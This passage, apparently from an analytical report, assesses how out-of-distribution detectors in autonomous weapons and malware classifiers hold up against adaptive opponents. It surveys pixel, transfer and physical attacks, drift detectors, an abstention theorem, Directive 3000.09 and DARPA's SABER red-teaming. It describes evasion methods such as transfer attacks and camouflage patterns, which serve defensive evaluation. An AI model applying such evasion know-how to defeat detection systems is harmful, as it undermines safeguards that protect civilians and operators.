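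| Limit | MSP, scores raised | MSP, scores lowered | Defended MSP, scores raised | Defended MSP, scores lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.81% | 68.44% | 77.65% | 77.65% |
| 4 | 25.06% | 48.73% | 69.98% | 69.71% |
| 8 | 3.76% | 27.89% | 52.65% | 52.29% |

At the highest limit, the defence raised AUROC from 3.76%, a nearly reversed ranking, to 52.65%, roughly chance. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the defended detector still accepted 90% of unfamiliar ones.

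The defence makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and scores them all. It takes the median score M, which a few extreme values can't shift much, and a measure σ of how widely the scores spread. Familiar images tend to have steadier scores, so they earn a bonus:

final score = min(M, S₉₅) + max(0, M − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/σ).

Here S₉₅ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.60, λ is 0.05, and two images both have a median of 0.80. The first has a spread of 0.01, so its final score is 0.60 + 0.20 × 6 = 1.80. The second has a spread of 0.10, so its final score is 0.60 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.90. An image with a median of 0.50, which is below S₉₅, keeps that score whatever its spread.

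The formula gives the bonus only to images that are already above S₉₅. If it is used as a halt trigger with the alarm set at S₉₅, the bonus never changes a decision, and all the protection comes from the median.

The noise also makes the detector worse on unattacked images. The team measured this with another base score, GEN, at several noise levels. With the least noise, AUROC was 91.15% on unattacked images and 18.94% when the strongest attack raised the scores. At the level the team chose, the figures were 84.72% and 54.32%. With the most noise, they were 58.84% and 50.46%, so the detector was poor in both conditions.

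The detector accepted 46% of unattacked, unfamiliar images at the noise level Stoica and colleagues chose, up from 32% at the lowest level. They describe the loss as minimal, but an army that expects new vehicle types more often than calculated pixel changes might well prefer less noise.

### Training on attacked images

Detectors can do much better if engineers train the underlying network on attacked images. Li, Chang and Chen (2025) compared their method, SaGD, with two earlier ones, ATOM and ATD, in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. The familiar images again came from CIFAR-10, and the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

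| Detector | AUROC without attack | AUROC under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| SaGD's network design with ordinary training | 96.11% | 72.02% |
| ATOM | 88.22% | 72.56% |
| ATD | 94.15% | 79.63% |
| SaGD | 95.77% | 94.70% |

SaGD scored only about a third of a point lower than ordinary training on unattacked images, and lost about one more point under attack. Its lowest AUROC across all five attacks in the study was 92.99%. Unlike ATOM and ATD, it doesn't need an extra set of unfamiliar images.

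These results look far better than the 52.65% from smoothing, but the attacks were probably easier. Li, Chang and Chen ran attacks from a public toolbox for 10 rounds, while Stoica and colleagues ran theirs for 40 rounds and aimed them at the detector's score. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, SaGD's AUROC rose from 87.26% without an attack to 88.13% under PGD, so that attack can hardly have been the worst case.

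SaGD's performance also depends on which attack engineers use to train it. When Li, Chang and Chen trained detectors with other attacks, most did substantially worse. One resisted the type of attack it was trained on well but might not cope with others. Doubling the permitted pixel change to 16 roughly doubled the share of unfamiliar images that SaGD accepted. An army using this method would have to guess both the kind of attack and its strength.

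### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence hasn't been seriously tested until someone who understands it has tried to break it. Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing: strong standard attacks, realistic images and classifiers, an account of how the defence counters an attack, and adaptive attacks designed around the defence. They don't regard the last level as the ultimate goal for an OOD detector. That is reasonable for a wildlife camera, but a weapon's detector needs adaptive testing because the enemy has every reason to adapt.

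The main results for the smoothing defence come from attacks on the original score, without the noise and the median. In a smaller test with five noisy copies and a limit of 4, Stoica and colleagues also attacked the complete defence. This adaptive attack was weaker than the simple one, leaving the detector's AUROC about 3 points higher. They attribute this to the random noise, which makes it harder to calculate which change to an image will help the attacker.

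That may be true, but an attacker who knows the defence can still use the simple attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. This test therefore didn't find the best adaptive attack. The team also says that attacks without inside knowledge couldn't reliably defeat the defence within the usual pixel limits, but gives no figures.

### The objection that no enemy can edit pixels

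In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They point out that an army can paint a truck but can't normally alter the pixels in an enemy drone's video, and that it is unlikely to have a copy of the drone's software.

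Their best evidence is a test with a Jeep. With full knowledge of three object detectors, they designed and printed patterns to disrupt them, then filmed the Jeep from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). When they added the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns worked only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera couldn't resolve them from higher up. A Hornet picks its target from 300 to 500 metres away, well beyond that range, though a better camera would let such patterns work from farther away.

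Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimate that an enemy might need patterns the size of football fields against aircraft that watch from much further away. They add that even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would fail once every 1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This calculation probably makes the defender's position look better than it is, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and failures would therefore tend to come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

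The test was also small. None of the three models had a class for Jeeps, two weren't designed for desert, and one often labeled the Jeep as a building. The study considered only hiding and left decoys for later work. The models had no OOD detector.

A separate experiment in the same report weakens the idea that secrecy protects a model. The RAND team trained a simple classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew.

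| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

With no inside knowledge, the attacker trained a substitute model on other data, designed an attack against it, and then used that attack on the real model. This is called a transfer attack. Keeping the model secret preserved only ten points of accuracy out of 65, and blurring the attacker's data to imitate a different camera preserved another two. The images and the classifier were very simple, and the team warns that results will vary, but a weapon's owner shouldn't count on secrecy alone.

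Two possible defences had drawbacks. Keeping spare models, each trained on a third of the data, reduced accuracy under the transferred attack from 18% to between 10% and 12%, because the spares were weaker. Shuffling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20%.

### Attacks without pixel editing or model access

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for weak spots using changes that are easier to imagine on a real object. They started with photographs of house numbers, which a detector trained on CIFAR-10 should flag. One search moved, rotated or stretched the photographs, another adjusted their colours, and a third used an image generator to make new house numbers. The searches used only the detector's score for each attempt and required no knowledge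 of how the detector worked.

The table compares these searches with ordinary small pixel changes.

| Detector | Original photographs | Pixel changes | Moved, rotated or stretched | Colours adjusted | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| SSD | 98.9% | 19.9% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 47.9% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

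All four detectors look almost perfect in the first column, the result a natural benchmark would report, but they are vulnerable to very different attacks. Changing the colours defeated the Mahalanobis detector but hardly affected CSI. ATOM's training protected it well against pixel changes but much less against generated images. CSI did best on the generated house numbers, but its AUROC was 48.4% when Yoon and colleagues generated faces instead.

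The result is more relevant to an army than results from pixel editing, because a workshop can change a decoy's colour and shape. But the test was digital, and the search received an exact score after every attempt. An enemy in the field would learn much less, at most whether a drone attacked, and would have to build or paint something for each attempt.

The infrared clothing that Zhu and colleagues tested shows that a physical attack can work, even against models its designers didn't use. But the clothing worked only at short range, so it doesn't resolve RAND's point about distance. It also hid people from object detectors, not OOD detectors. There is no known published physical attack on an OOD detector's score that uses a military object at drone range.

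An enemy who breaks into the system can edit pixels. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) tested this with video of nine military and civilian vehicles. They designed one faint pattern with full knowledge of the object detector and laid it digitally over the video. A pattern designed on two of the vehicles cut the median detection score for the other seven by more than 95%. The reduction was similar for a pattern designed at 1,500 metres and tested at other distances.

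Van Lier and colleagues consider such complete access unlikely because military systems are well secured. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an intruder with access often has more practical options than calculating adversarial examples. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence would not protect against physical methods such as painted camouflage or plywood decoys.

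RAND's objection to printed patterns is convincing at long range, but it should give little reassurance to anyone relying on an OOD detector. RAND discounts these attacks because an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide. Nets, thermal covers and ordinary paint require no knowledge of the model. Laboratory attacks are useful for finding out how badly a detector can fail, even if the enemy causes the failure in some other way.

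The report also describes a cheap measure that retraining can defeat. In simulated radar images, small reflectors on the vehicles reduced an object detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining on images with the reflectors brought it back to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no measurable effect.

### A guarantee for a classifier that may abstain

Testing can only reveal the worst attack somebody has found. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a limit that holds for any inputs, including ones nobody has thought of. The attacker can know everything about the classifier and have unlimited computing power, but the classifier may abstain (decline to label an input).

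The training examples come from a distribution P, such as ordinary images of trucks and tanks. The inputs in use can come from any other distribution Q, or an enemy can pick them one by one. The theorem guarantees that both the rate of wrong labels on the enemy's inputs and the rate of abstentions on new inputs from P are small. Without the limit on abstentions, a classifier could avoid all wrong labels by always abstaining.

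The result assumes that a fixed rule f determines the correct label of every input, and that f belongs to a class of rules that the designer chose in advance. The class must also have a limited VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval can include both, either or neither of any two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

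The training examples must be independent draws from P with correct labels. The algorithm also needs an unlabeled batch of the enemy's inputs before it decides which to answer, and a procedure that finds the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on given data. Goldwasser and colleagues also give guarantees for cases where no rule in the class is perfect, and for new inputs from Q that weren't in the batch.

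A simplified version of the argument, for a finite list of N rules, shows where the guarantee comes from. The algorithm picks a rule h that fits all n training examples. It then looks for another rule c that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the enemy's inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever c and h disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule is left.

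The correct rule f also fits all the training examples, so the search covers it. When the search ends, h can therefore disagree with f on, and so mislabel, at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The abstentions on P are limited because rules that agree on many training examples rarely disagree elsewhere in P. If two rules disagree on more than a share γ of P, the chance that none of the n examples reveals it is at most e^(−γn). There are fewer than N² pairs of rules. Except with a small probability δ, any two rules that agree on all the examples therefore disagree on no more than

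γ = [2 ln N + ln(1/δ)] / n

of P. Each round adds at most γ to the abstentions on P, so their total is at most γ/ε. Choosing ε = √γ makes the two limits equal:

wrong labels on Q ≤ √γ, and abstentions on P ≤ √γ.

With a million rules, 10,000 training examples and δ = 1%, both limits are 5.7%. With a million examples they are 0.57%, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. For an infinite class, d replaces ln N, and the limit shrinks as √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors.

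A modern neural network is far outside the range where this formula is useful. If d were a million and an army had 100,000 labelled images, √(d/n) would be about 3.2, and a limit of 320% is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Also, no practical training method guarantees finding the network with the fewest errors.

Good decoys may violate the assumption of a fixed rule, because if a replica and a real tank produce the same image, no rule based on that image can label both correctly. The algorithm also needs a batch of images, while a drone usually has to decide about one truck at a time. An army could run the algorithm on a week of pooled footage, but the enemy could then switch to a different test distribution Q.

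### Abstaining on everything the enemy sends

The theorem limits abstentions on P, the ordinary inputs, but not on Q. Suppose a classifier uses one measurement and calls anything above some cut-off a tank. All the trucks in the training data measure less than 4, and all the tanks more than 6. Cut-offs of 4.5 and 5.5 both fit the data perfectly. If the enemy sends only vehicles that measure 5, the two cut-offs disagree on every one, so the algorithm abstains every time.

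The algorithm would label an object that measures 100 a "tank", although the training data contained nothing like it, because every rule that fits the data gives that label. The algorithm abstains when plausible rules give different labels, whereas an OOD detector flags whatever looks unfamiliar. The algorithm's label for such an object is only as reliable as the assumption that the correct rule is a simple cut-off.

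For natural shift, abstentions may stay manageable. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. Then, for new inputs from Q,

abstentions on Q ≤ abstentions on P + D.

If the classifier abstains on 2% of ordinary images and light fog changes the distribution by D = 10%, it abstains on at most 12% of the foggy images. An enemy who sends only things that never occur in P raises D to 100%, and the formula then puts no limit on how often the classifier abstains. On a weapon without a link to an operator, these abstentions would protect the enemy's vehicles, just as the detector's flag on a striped truck does.

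The limit on wrong labels in the argument above is also weaker than it seems, because it applies to their share of all the enemy's inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. Suppose the enemy sends 1,000 vehicles, and the classifier abstains on 950 and mislabels the other 50. The error rate is 5%, within the limit of 5.7%, even though every label the weapon could act on is wrong.

A better algorithm could not remove the problem of abstentions. The training data fit both a rule that calls every vehicle measuring 5 a tank and a rule that calls every one of them a truck. No matter how an algorithm labels these vehicles, at least half of its labels are wrong under one of the two rules. It can avoid those errors only by abstaining, unless someone supplies the correct label for a few of the new vehicles.

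## Malware classifiers: drift detectors tested against real opponents

Researchers who study malware (harmful software) have built classifiers that abstain on unfamiliar programs and leave them for a person to label. They can test these classifiers on shift that real opponents caused, because criminals change their malware partly to escape detection and some large collections record when each sample turned up. A researcher can therefore train a classifier on one year's programs and measure how well a drift detector would have worked on the next year's. Nobody is known to have published a comparable record for weapons.

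Malware researchers call almost any distribution shift over time "concept drift", and they call an OOD detector for it a "drift detector". *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) also gives "concept drift" a narrower meaning, a change in p(y|x). This happens, for example, when a new family of malware has the same features as harmless apps, as a perfect replica would share the features of a real tank. The paper uses the broad meaning because it is very hard to tell how much of a classifier's error comes from each kind of shift.

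The main tests use Drebin, a classifier for Android apps. It checks an app for a long list of components, such as permissions and web addresses, and adds up the weights of those it finds. It classifies the app as malicious or harmless depending on which side of a boundary the total falls.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

By 2018, researchers had published F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of up to 0.99 for Android malware classifiers. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two mistakes in experimental design commonly inflated such scores.

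One mistake is to ignore time when splitting the data into training and test sets. If a new family of 100 variants appears in March, a random split that uses 80% of the data for training puts about 80 of them in the training set. The other 20 are near-copies of those 80. A classifier trained in February would have had none of the 100 to learn from. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require every training sample to be older than every test sample.

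The other mistake is testing on an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless apps. A classifier that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.92 if half of the test apps are malicious. If only a tenth are malicious, its F1 drops to 0.77, though most of its alarms are still right. This difference in the share of malware between the laboratory and the app store is a form of label shift.

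Testing in chronological order requires reliable dates, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) lists only a few older malware collections that researchers used to study drift. Large pretrained models have also made chronological order harder to enforce. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that its system's detection rate averaged about 93% over nine months of Windows samples, with no clear decline. But the underlying model was newer than all of the samples, so its training data may have included them or reports about them.

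### How much accuracy declines

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Android test. It uses 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, with several classifiers trained on the oldest ones. The table shows results for LightGBM, a common classifier built from decision trees, using features extracted without running the apps. AUROC here measures how well the classifier ranks malicious apps above harmless ones.

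| Test apps | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the training period | 91.6% | 98.4% |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3% | 82.3% |
| Later years | 35.7% | 84.0% |

AUROC fell much less than F1, which suggests the classifier could still rank apps fairly well but its old cut-off no longer suited them. The scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 32 points for the 2016–2017 F1.

The labels aren't perfect either. Kamol and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they dropped apps flagged by one to three. Malware that every antivirus program missed would count as harmless, and dropping the doubtful apps probably made the test easier.

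Windows classifiers have declined less in recent tests, though over shorter periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 of one standard model fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a classifier trained on three months of Windows samples against each later month. Its AUROC never fell below 99.86%, but a threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in the worst month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. Depending on the month, the classifier detected 70% to 96% of samples from these new families, compared with 97% to 99% from known families.

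An overall detection rate can hide weaker detection of new malware. If 18% of the malware is new and the classifier catches 70% of it and 98% of the rest, it still catches 93% overall. If an opponent stops using the old families, the overall rate falls to 70%.

### How Transcend and CADE reject a sample

Transcend, a system from 2017, scores how unusual a sample is for the class that the classifier has assigned to it. It first needs a measure of oddness, α. With Drebin, Barbero and colleagues used closeness to the boundary, so an app that only just counts as harmless is odd for a harmless app. The score is a p-value:

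p = (known examples of that class with oddness of at least α) / (all known examples of that class).

If the classifier labels a new app harmless, and 30 of 1,000 known harmless apps lie at least as close to the boundary, p is 3%. Each class has its own threshold, and if the threshold for harmless apps were 10%, Transcend would reject the label. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted apps from the training year while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

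This type of p-value comes from conformal prediction, which can guarantee a maximum error rate if new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Drift breaks that assumption and removes the guarantee. Transcend treats a low p-value as a sign of drift.

Closeness to the boundary is a risky measure against an opponent. An app that lies deeper on the harmless side than every known app gets a p-value of 100%, however strange it is in other ways, so malware that imitated harmless apps thoroughly enough would pass. A good replica would probably get past a detector based on the classifier's confidence in the same way. Transcend can use other measures, such as distance from the class average.

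CADE, from 2021, does work with distance. It trains a separate network that turns each sample into a short list of numbers, with samples of the same class close together and different classes far apart. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, give its score for class i as

anomaly = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / (b·mᵢ),

where dᵢ is the sample's distance from the centre of the class, mᵢ is the median distance of the training samples in that class, and b is a constant. If b is 1, the median is 2 and a new sample lies 8 away, the score is 3. CADE calculates this for every class and keeps the lowest score, so a sample counts as drifting only if it fits none of them. CADE also explains what makes a sample new, which would help a person who has to review it. Its successor DREAM, described in *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection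 and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), trains the network on known behaviours as well.

*DRMD* (2025) describes how a rejected program can be quarantined until an analyst inspects it. Drift scores can also be used to select samples for labelling and retraining, and researchers commonly test both approaches in monthly rounds. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that an analyst inspects a fixed number of samples, rather than every sample past a threshold. In most of their experiments, the analyst inspects the 500 most drifted samples, which is about 8% of a month's programs in their Windows collection.

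### What rejection catches and what it costs

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent, their improved version of Transcend, on 259,235 Android apps. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on each month from 2015 to 2018. The table gives F1 averaged over those 48 months for three ways of calculating the p-values. The last column is the F1 the classifier would have had on the rejected apps, so lower is better.

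| Method | No rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the original Transcend | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| One split of the training data | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Majority vote over ten splits | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |

This is a large improvement under shift that real opponents helped to cause. Using the classifier's own probabilities to reject apps worked much less well, with an F1 of 0.39 to 0.53 on accepted apps.

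*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that an accurate classifier isn't necessarily good at identifying which of its answers to withhold under drift, and that elaborate scores may not beat simple ones based on the classifier's probabilities. The paper did not test Transcendent, so its findings don't directly contradict the Transcendent result.

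The zeros in the last column also don't show that the classifier would have mislabelled every rejected app, although Barbero and colleagues interpret them that way. F1 ignores harmless apps that the classifier correctly calls harmless, so a rejected group with 10 missed malicious apps and 90 correctly labelled harmless ones would still have an F1 of zero.

Many of the apps Transcendent rejected were probably harmless. It rejected about 26 apps a day, but the collection averages only about 14 malicious apps a day. Even if it rejected every malicious app, nearly half of the rejections would have been harmless. We can't tell from the F1 scores how many of those harmless apps the classifier had labelled correctly.

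In a second test, a classifier trained on one month of data made 23,015 errors over the next 59 months without rejection. With the best rejection thresholds, only 2,187 errors remained among the accepted apps, a reduction of 90%. The published precision and recall fit these counts only if "positive" means harmless. On that reading, rejection removed all 19,486 false alarms but only 1,342 (38%) of the 3,529 cases in which malware was classified as harmless, which are the errors that matter most to a defender.

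Harmless software can also overwhelm the reviewers when it changes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested a filter that sends suspicious files to a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs a program and records its behaviour. The filter sent 0.09% of harmless files to the sandbox when they were built with familiar toolchains, the software that developers use to build programs, and 29.9% when the toolchain was unfamiliar. An ordinary switch to a new toolchain would thus have created over 300 times as much work, without any opponent.

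How researchers build a test collection matters here as much as it does for photographs. The original Transcend study simulated drift by combining two separate app collections. Barbero and colleagues found that the study's training and test malware differed from each other far more than malware from successive periods did in their own data, which would have made drifting apps easier to spot.

### RAND's shelf life for a classifier

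The US Air Force asked RAND to study what AI cannot do for military users, and RAND produced a five-volume report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. In the second volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. They found distribution shift in standard datasets for both tasks, though how easily it could be detected depended on the dataset.

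Steier and colleagues also found that training data must be recent as well as good. But discarding old data leaves less to train on, which limits how well the model can perform. An army that trained a classifier only on last month's data about trucks would have the same problem, with far fewer examples.

They recommend dividing a dataset into segments to see how performance changes over time. This gives a decay rate, and from that a shelf life, or how long the system can run before it needs complete retraining. In the Windows figures in *AsmRAG*, for example, F1 fell by 4.3 points over roughly 13 months, or about 0.3 points a month. If the owner needs an F1 of at least 0.90 and the decline is steady, the model lasts about 15 months from mid-2023.

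A steady decline is a doubtful assumption when an opponent controls the change. *CITADEL* (2025) describes malware drift as often abrupt and unpredictable.

RAND also recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares old and new values of one measurement, such as file size. Its statistic is

D = the largest difference between the share of old samples and the share of new samples below any given value.

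If 20% of old programs are smaller than 1 MB and 50% of new ones are, D is at least 0.30. With a very large set of old samples, about 20 new ones are enough to make a difference of 0.30 significant at the usual 5% level, but a difference of 0.05 requires more than 700. Antivirus companies can collect that many programs quickly, but a drone unit may not film 700 enemy vehicles before the paint changes again. A significant difference also doesn't show that the classifier is making more mistakes.

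### Quarantined files and moving trucks

The malware results are the best available evidence on how well detectors handle changes made by opponents, but not all of the changes were meant to evade detection. Criminals also adopt new ways to make money, and developers of harmless apps add features. Barbero and colleagues found that Transcendent rejected more malware as the classifier got worse, while the share of harmless apps it rejected stayed fairly stable. This suggests that changes in malware caused most of the decline, though it can't show why criminals made them.

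Researchers tested Transcend and CADE on existing malware, whose authors had been trying to get past app stores and antivirus products rather than these detectors. The drift is engineered, but it isn't an adaptive attack on the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot did attack a classifier and a drift detector together, and found that an attack that works on the classifier may work poorly on the drift detector because the two are built differently.

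Keeping a malware classifier up to date with drift doesn't seem to protect it much against deliberate attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls coping with drift and resisting attacks "largely orthogonal", since retraining on new samples restored some accuracy but barely reduced the success of attacks. Attacks may still get easier as a classifier ages. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) found that classifiers resisted attacks less well as the gap between training and test data grew, and that retraining only partly solved this.

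The opponents' goals also differ. A malware author gains nothing by making a program look strange, because quarantine would stop it, whereas the crew of a striped truck benefits if the truck's strange appearance makes a weapon halt. Malware tests therefore provide some evidence about enemies who want to pass as familiar, such as decoy makers, but very little about enemies who want to trigger the detector.

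Malware analysts often have enough time and capacity to check the files a drift detector rejects. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to Kamol and colleagues. Nobody can label all of those by hand, but analysts can choose which ones to examine. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, about three times as many as Transcendent rejected. A file can also stay in quarantine over a weekend, whereas a Hornet's operator has only seconds.

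Malware analysts are also at a disadvantage in one respect, because a malware author can release a new variant with almost no effort, whereas an army needs time to repaint its trucks.

But a weapon's developers would find it harder to learn from rejections. A quarantined file remains available, so an analyst can check whether the rejection was right and add the file, correctly labelled, to the training data. When a weapon with no link to its operator halts an attack on a truck, the truck drives away. Unless someone recovers the footage and can identify the truck, the developers never learn whether the halt spared a civilian or an enemy vehicle.

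## Directive 3000.09, SABER and a trial with Marines: testing against an adaptive enemy

Weapons developers rarely have a record of how real opponents adapted, like the one malware researchers use, so they need people to play the enemy.

The US defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts an informal trial against adaptive opponents in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot running the software to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game, which any Marine could win by reaching the robot and touching it undetected.

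The system detected none of the eight Marines who took part, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which quotes the book. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that the robot stood in the middle of a roundabout.

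### What eight Marines can show

The story comes from Phil Root, a senior DARPA official who had no obvious reason to invent a failure of his own agency's software. It is still an anecdote, and the retellings don't describe the sensor or explain how the other three Marines got through. They also don't give the detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the robot on the seventh day, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the tricks.

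Eight misses out of eight is nevertheless a strong result. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for approaches like these was at least 69%. But four of the Marines worked in pairs, so there may have been as few as four separate approaches, which lowers that minimum to 47%. Either rate would be far too high for a system meant to protect soldiers.

The Marines apparently had no access to the software, but they had watched engineers train it for six days, which was enough to guess that it could recognize little besides a walking person. Scharre uses the trial to illustrate distribution shift. The somersaults were covariate shift, since a somersaulting Marine is still a person, while the box and the tree were concealment.

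None of the accounts mentions an out-of-distribution detector. A detector that scored only objects the system had marked would have had nothing to score, as with the soldiers under thermal cloaks.

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial is more useful as an example of how to test, because it gave people a reason to beat the system, let them choose how, and took only a day.

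### What the directive requires

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests and accompanying training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

The Department of Defense's 2012 version also named adaptive adversaries, but didn't mention countermeasures in that clause. It required the measures to "ensure" that the weapon would work. Scharre (2023) calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of trials can ensure success against an adaptive enemy. However, the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

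Testers only have to consider countermeasures that are "realistic and practicable". A cardboard box or a can of paint qualifies, but somersaulting for 300 metres towards a guarded position probably doesn't, since a human sentry would notice. Testers could also use this wording to exclude countermeasures that merely seem silly. An army that had never seen tyres on a bomber's wings might well have left them out of its tests.

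The directive defines failure to include any loss of intended function, and it states that reducing failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets". A weapon whose OOD detector halts it whenever a striped army truck appears is therefore failing, even if it never hits a civilian vehicle, and a test that counts only wrong attacks would miss that failure.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data, though it sets no time limit. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that someone will monitor its environment and data for changes that could cause failures.

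Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new approval if the expected countermeasures differ so much that the previous approval doesn't cover them. A slightly different stripe pattern presumably wouldn't require a new approval, but the enemy's first use of good replicas might. If the enemy changes countermeasures every few weeks, two rounds of approval could easily take longer than a countermeasure lasts. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals when the military need is urgent.

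Many weapons don't need these approvals. A drone that attacks only the truck its operator picked would be exempt because it would count as semi-autonomous. An automatic interceptor that defends a staffed base against incoming drones under an operator's supervision would also be exempt. The testing requirements still apply to both.

Under the directive, the Pentagon's chief AI officer issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the director of operational testing oversees standards for realistic trials. The directive sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of trials, and it doesn't require an OOD detector.

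### A directive due for replacement

These clauses may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), so the update was due by 3 September. The law firm thinks it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

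The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The new version, approved in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

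If people move from starting attacks to monitoring them, testing will matter more. An operator who has to choose the target will usually look at it first, but someone who monitors several weapons may look only when the software flags something, and it may never flag a good replica.

### SABER and its red teams

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to test military AI against a thinking opponent. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much research has gone into coping with natural shift, but the battlefield risk from an enemy who controls the input remains largely unknown. Researchers have usually tested attacks in simulations or physical settings with "relatively pristine control".

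DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that laboratory researchers have complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy normally has neither, so laboratory results may exaggerate the danger. They may also understate it, because an enemy can combine methods that researchers study separately. Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm.

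SABER uses a red team, a group that imitates an enemy's attacks so that the defenders can learn from the ones that succeed. The red team's targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA plans repeated exercises in battlefield conditions, and the teams will develop new techniques between exercises. Repetition matters because a single exercise, like the search for the ImageNet-O photographs, gives the opponent only one chance to adapt.

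SABER covers the kind of AI that a target classifier uses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and accepts attacks on the whole system, such as tampering with the environment a model runs in.

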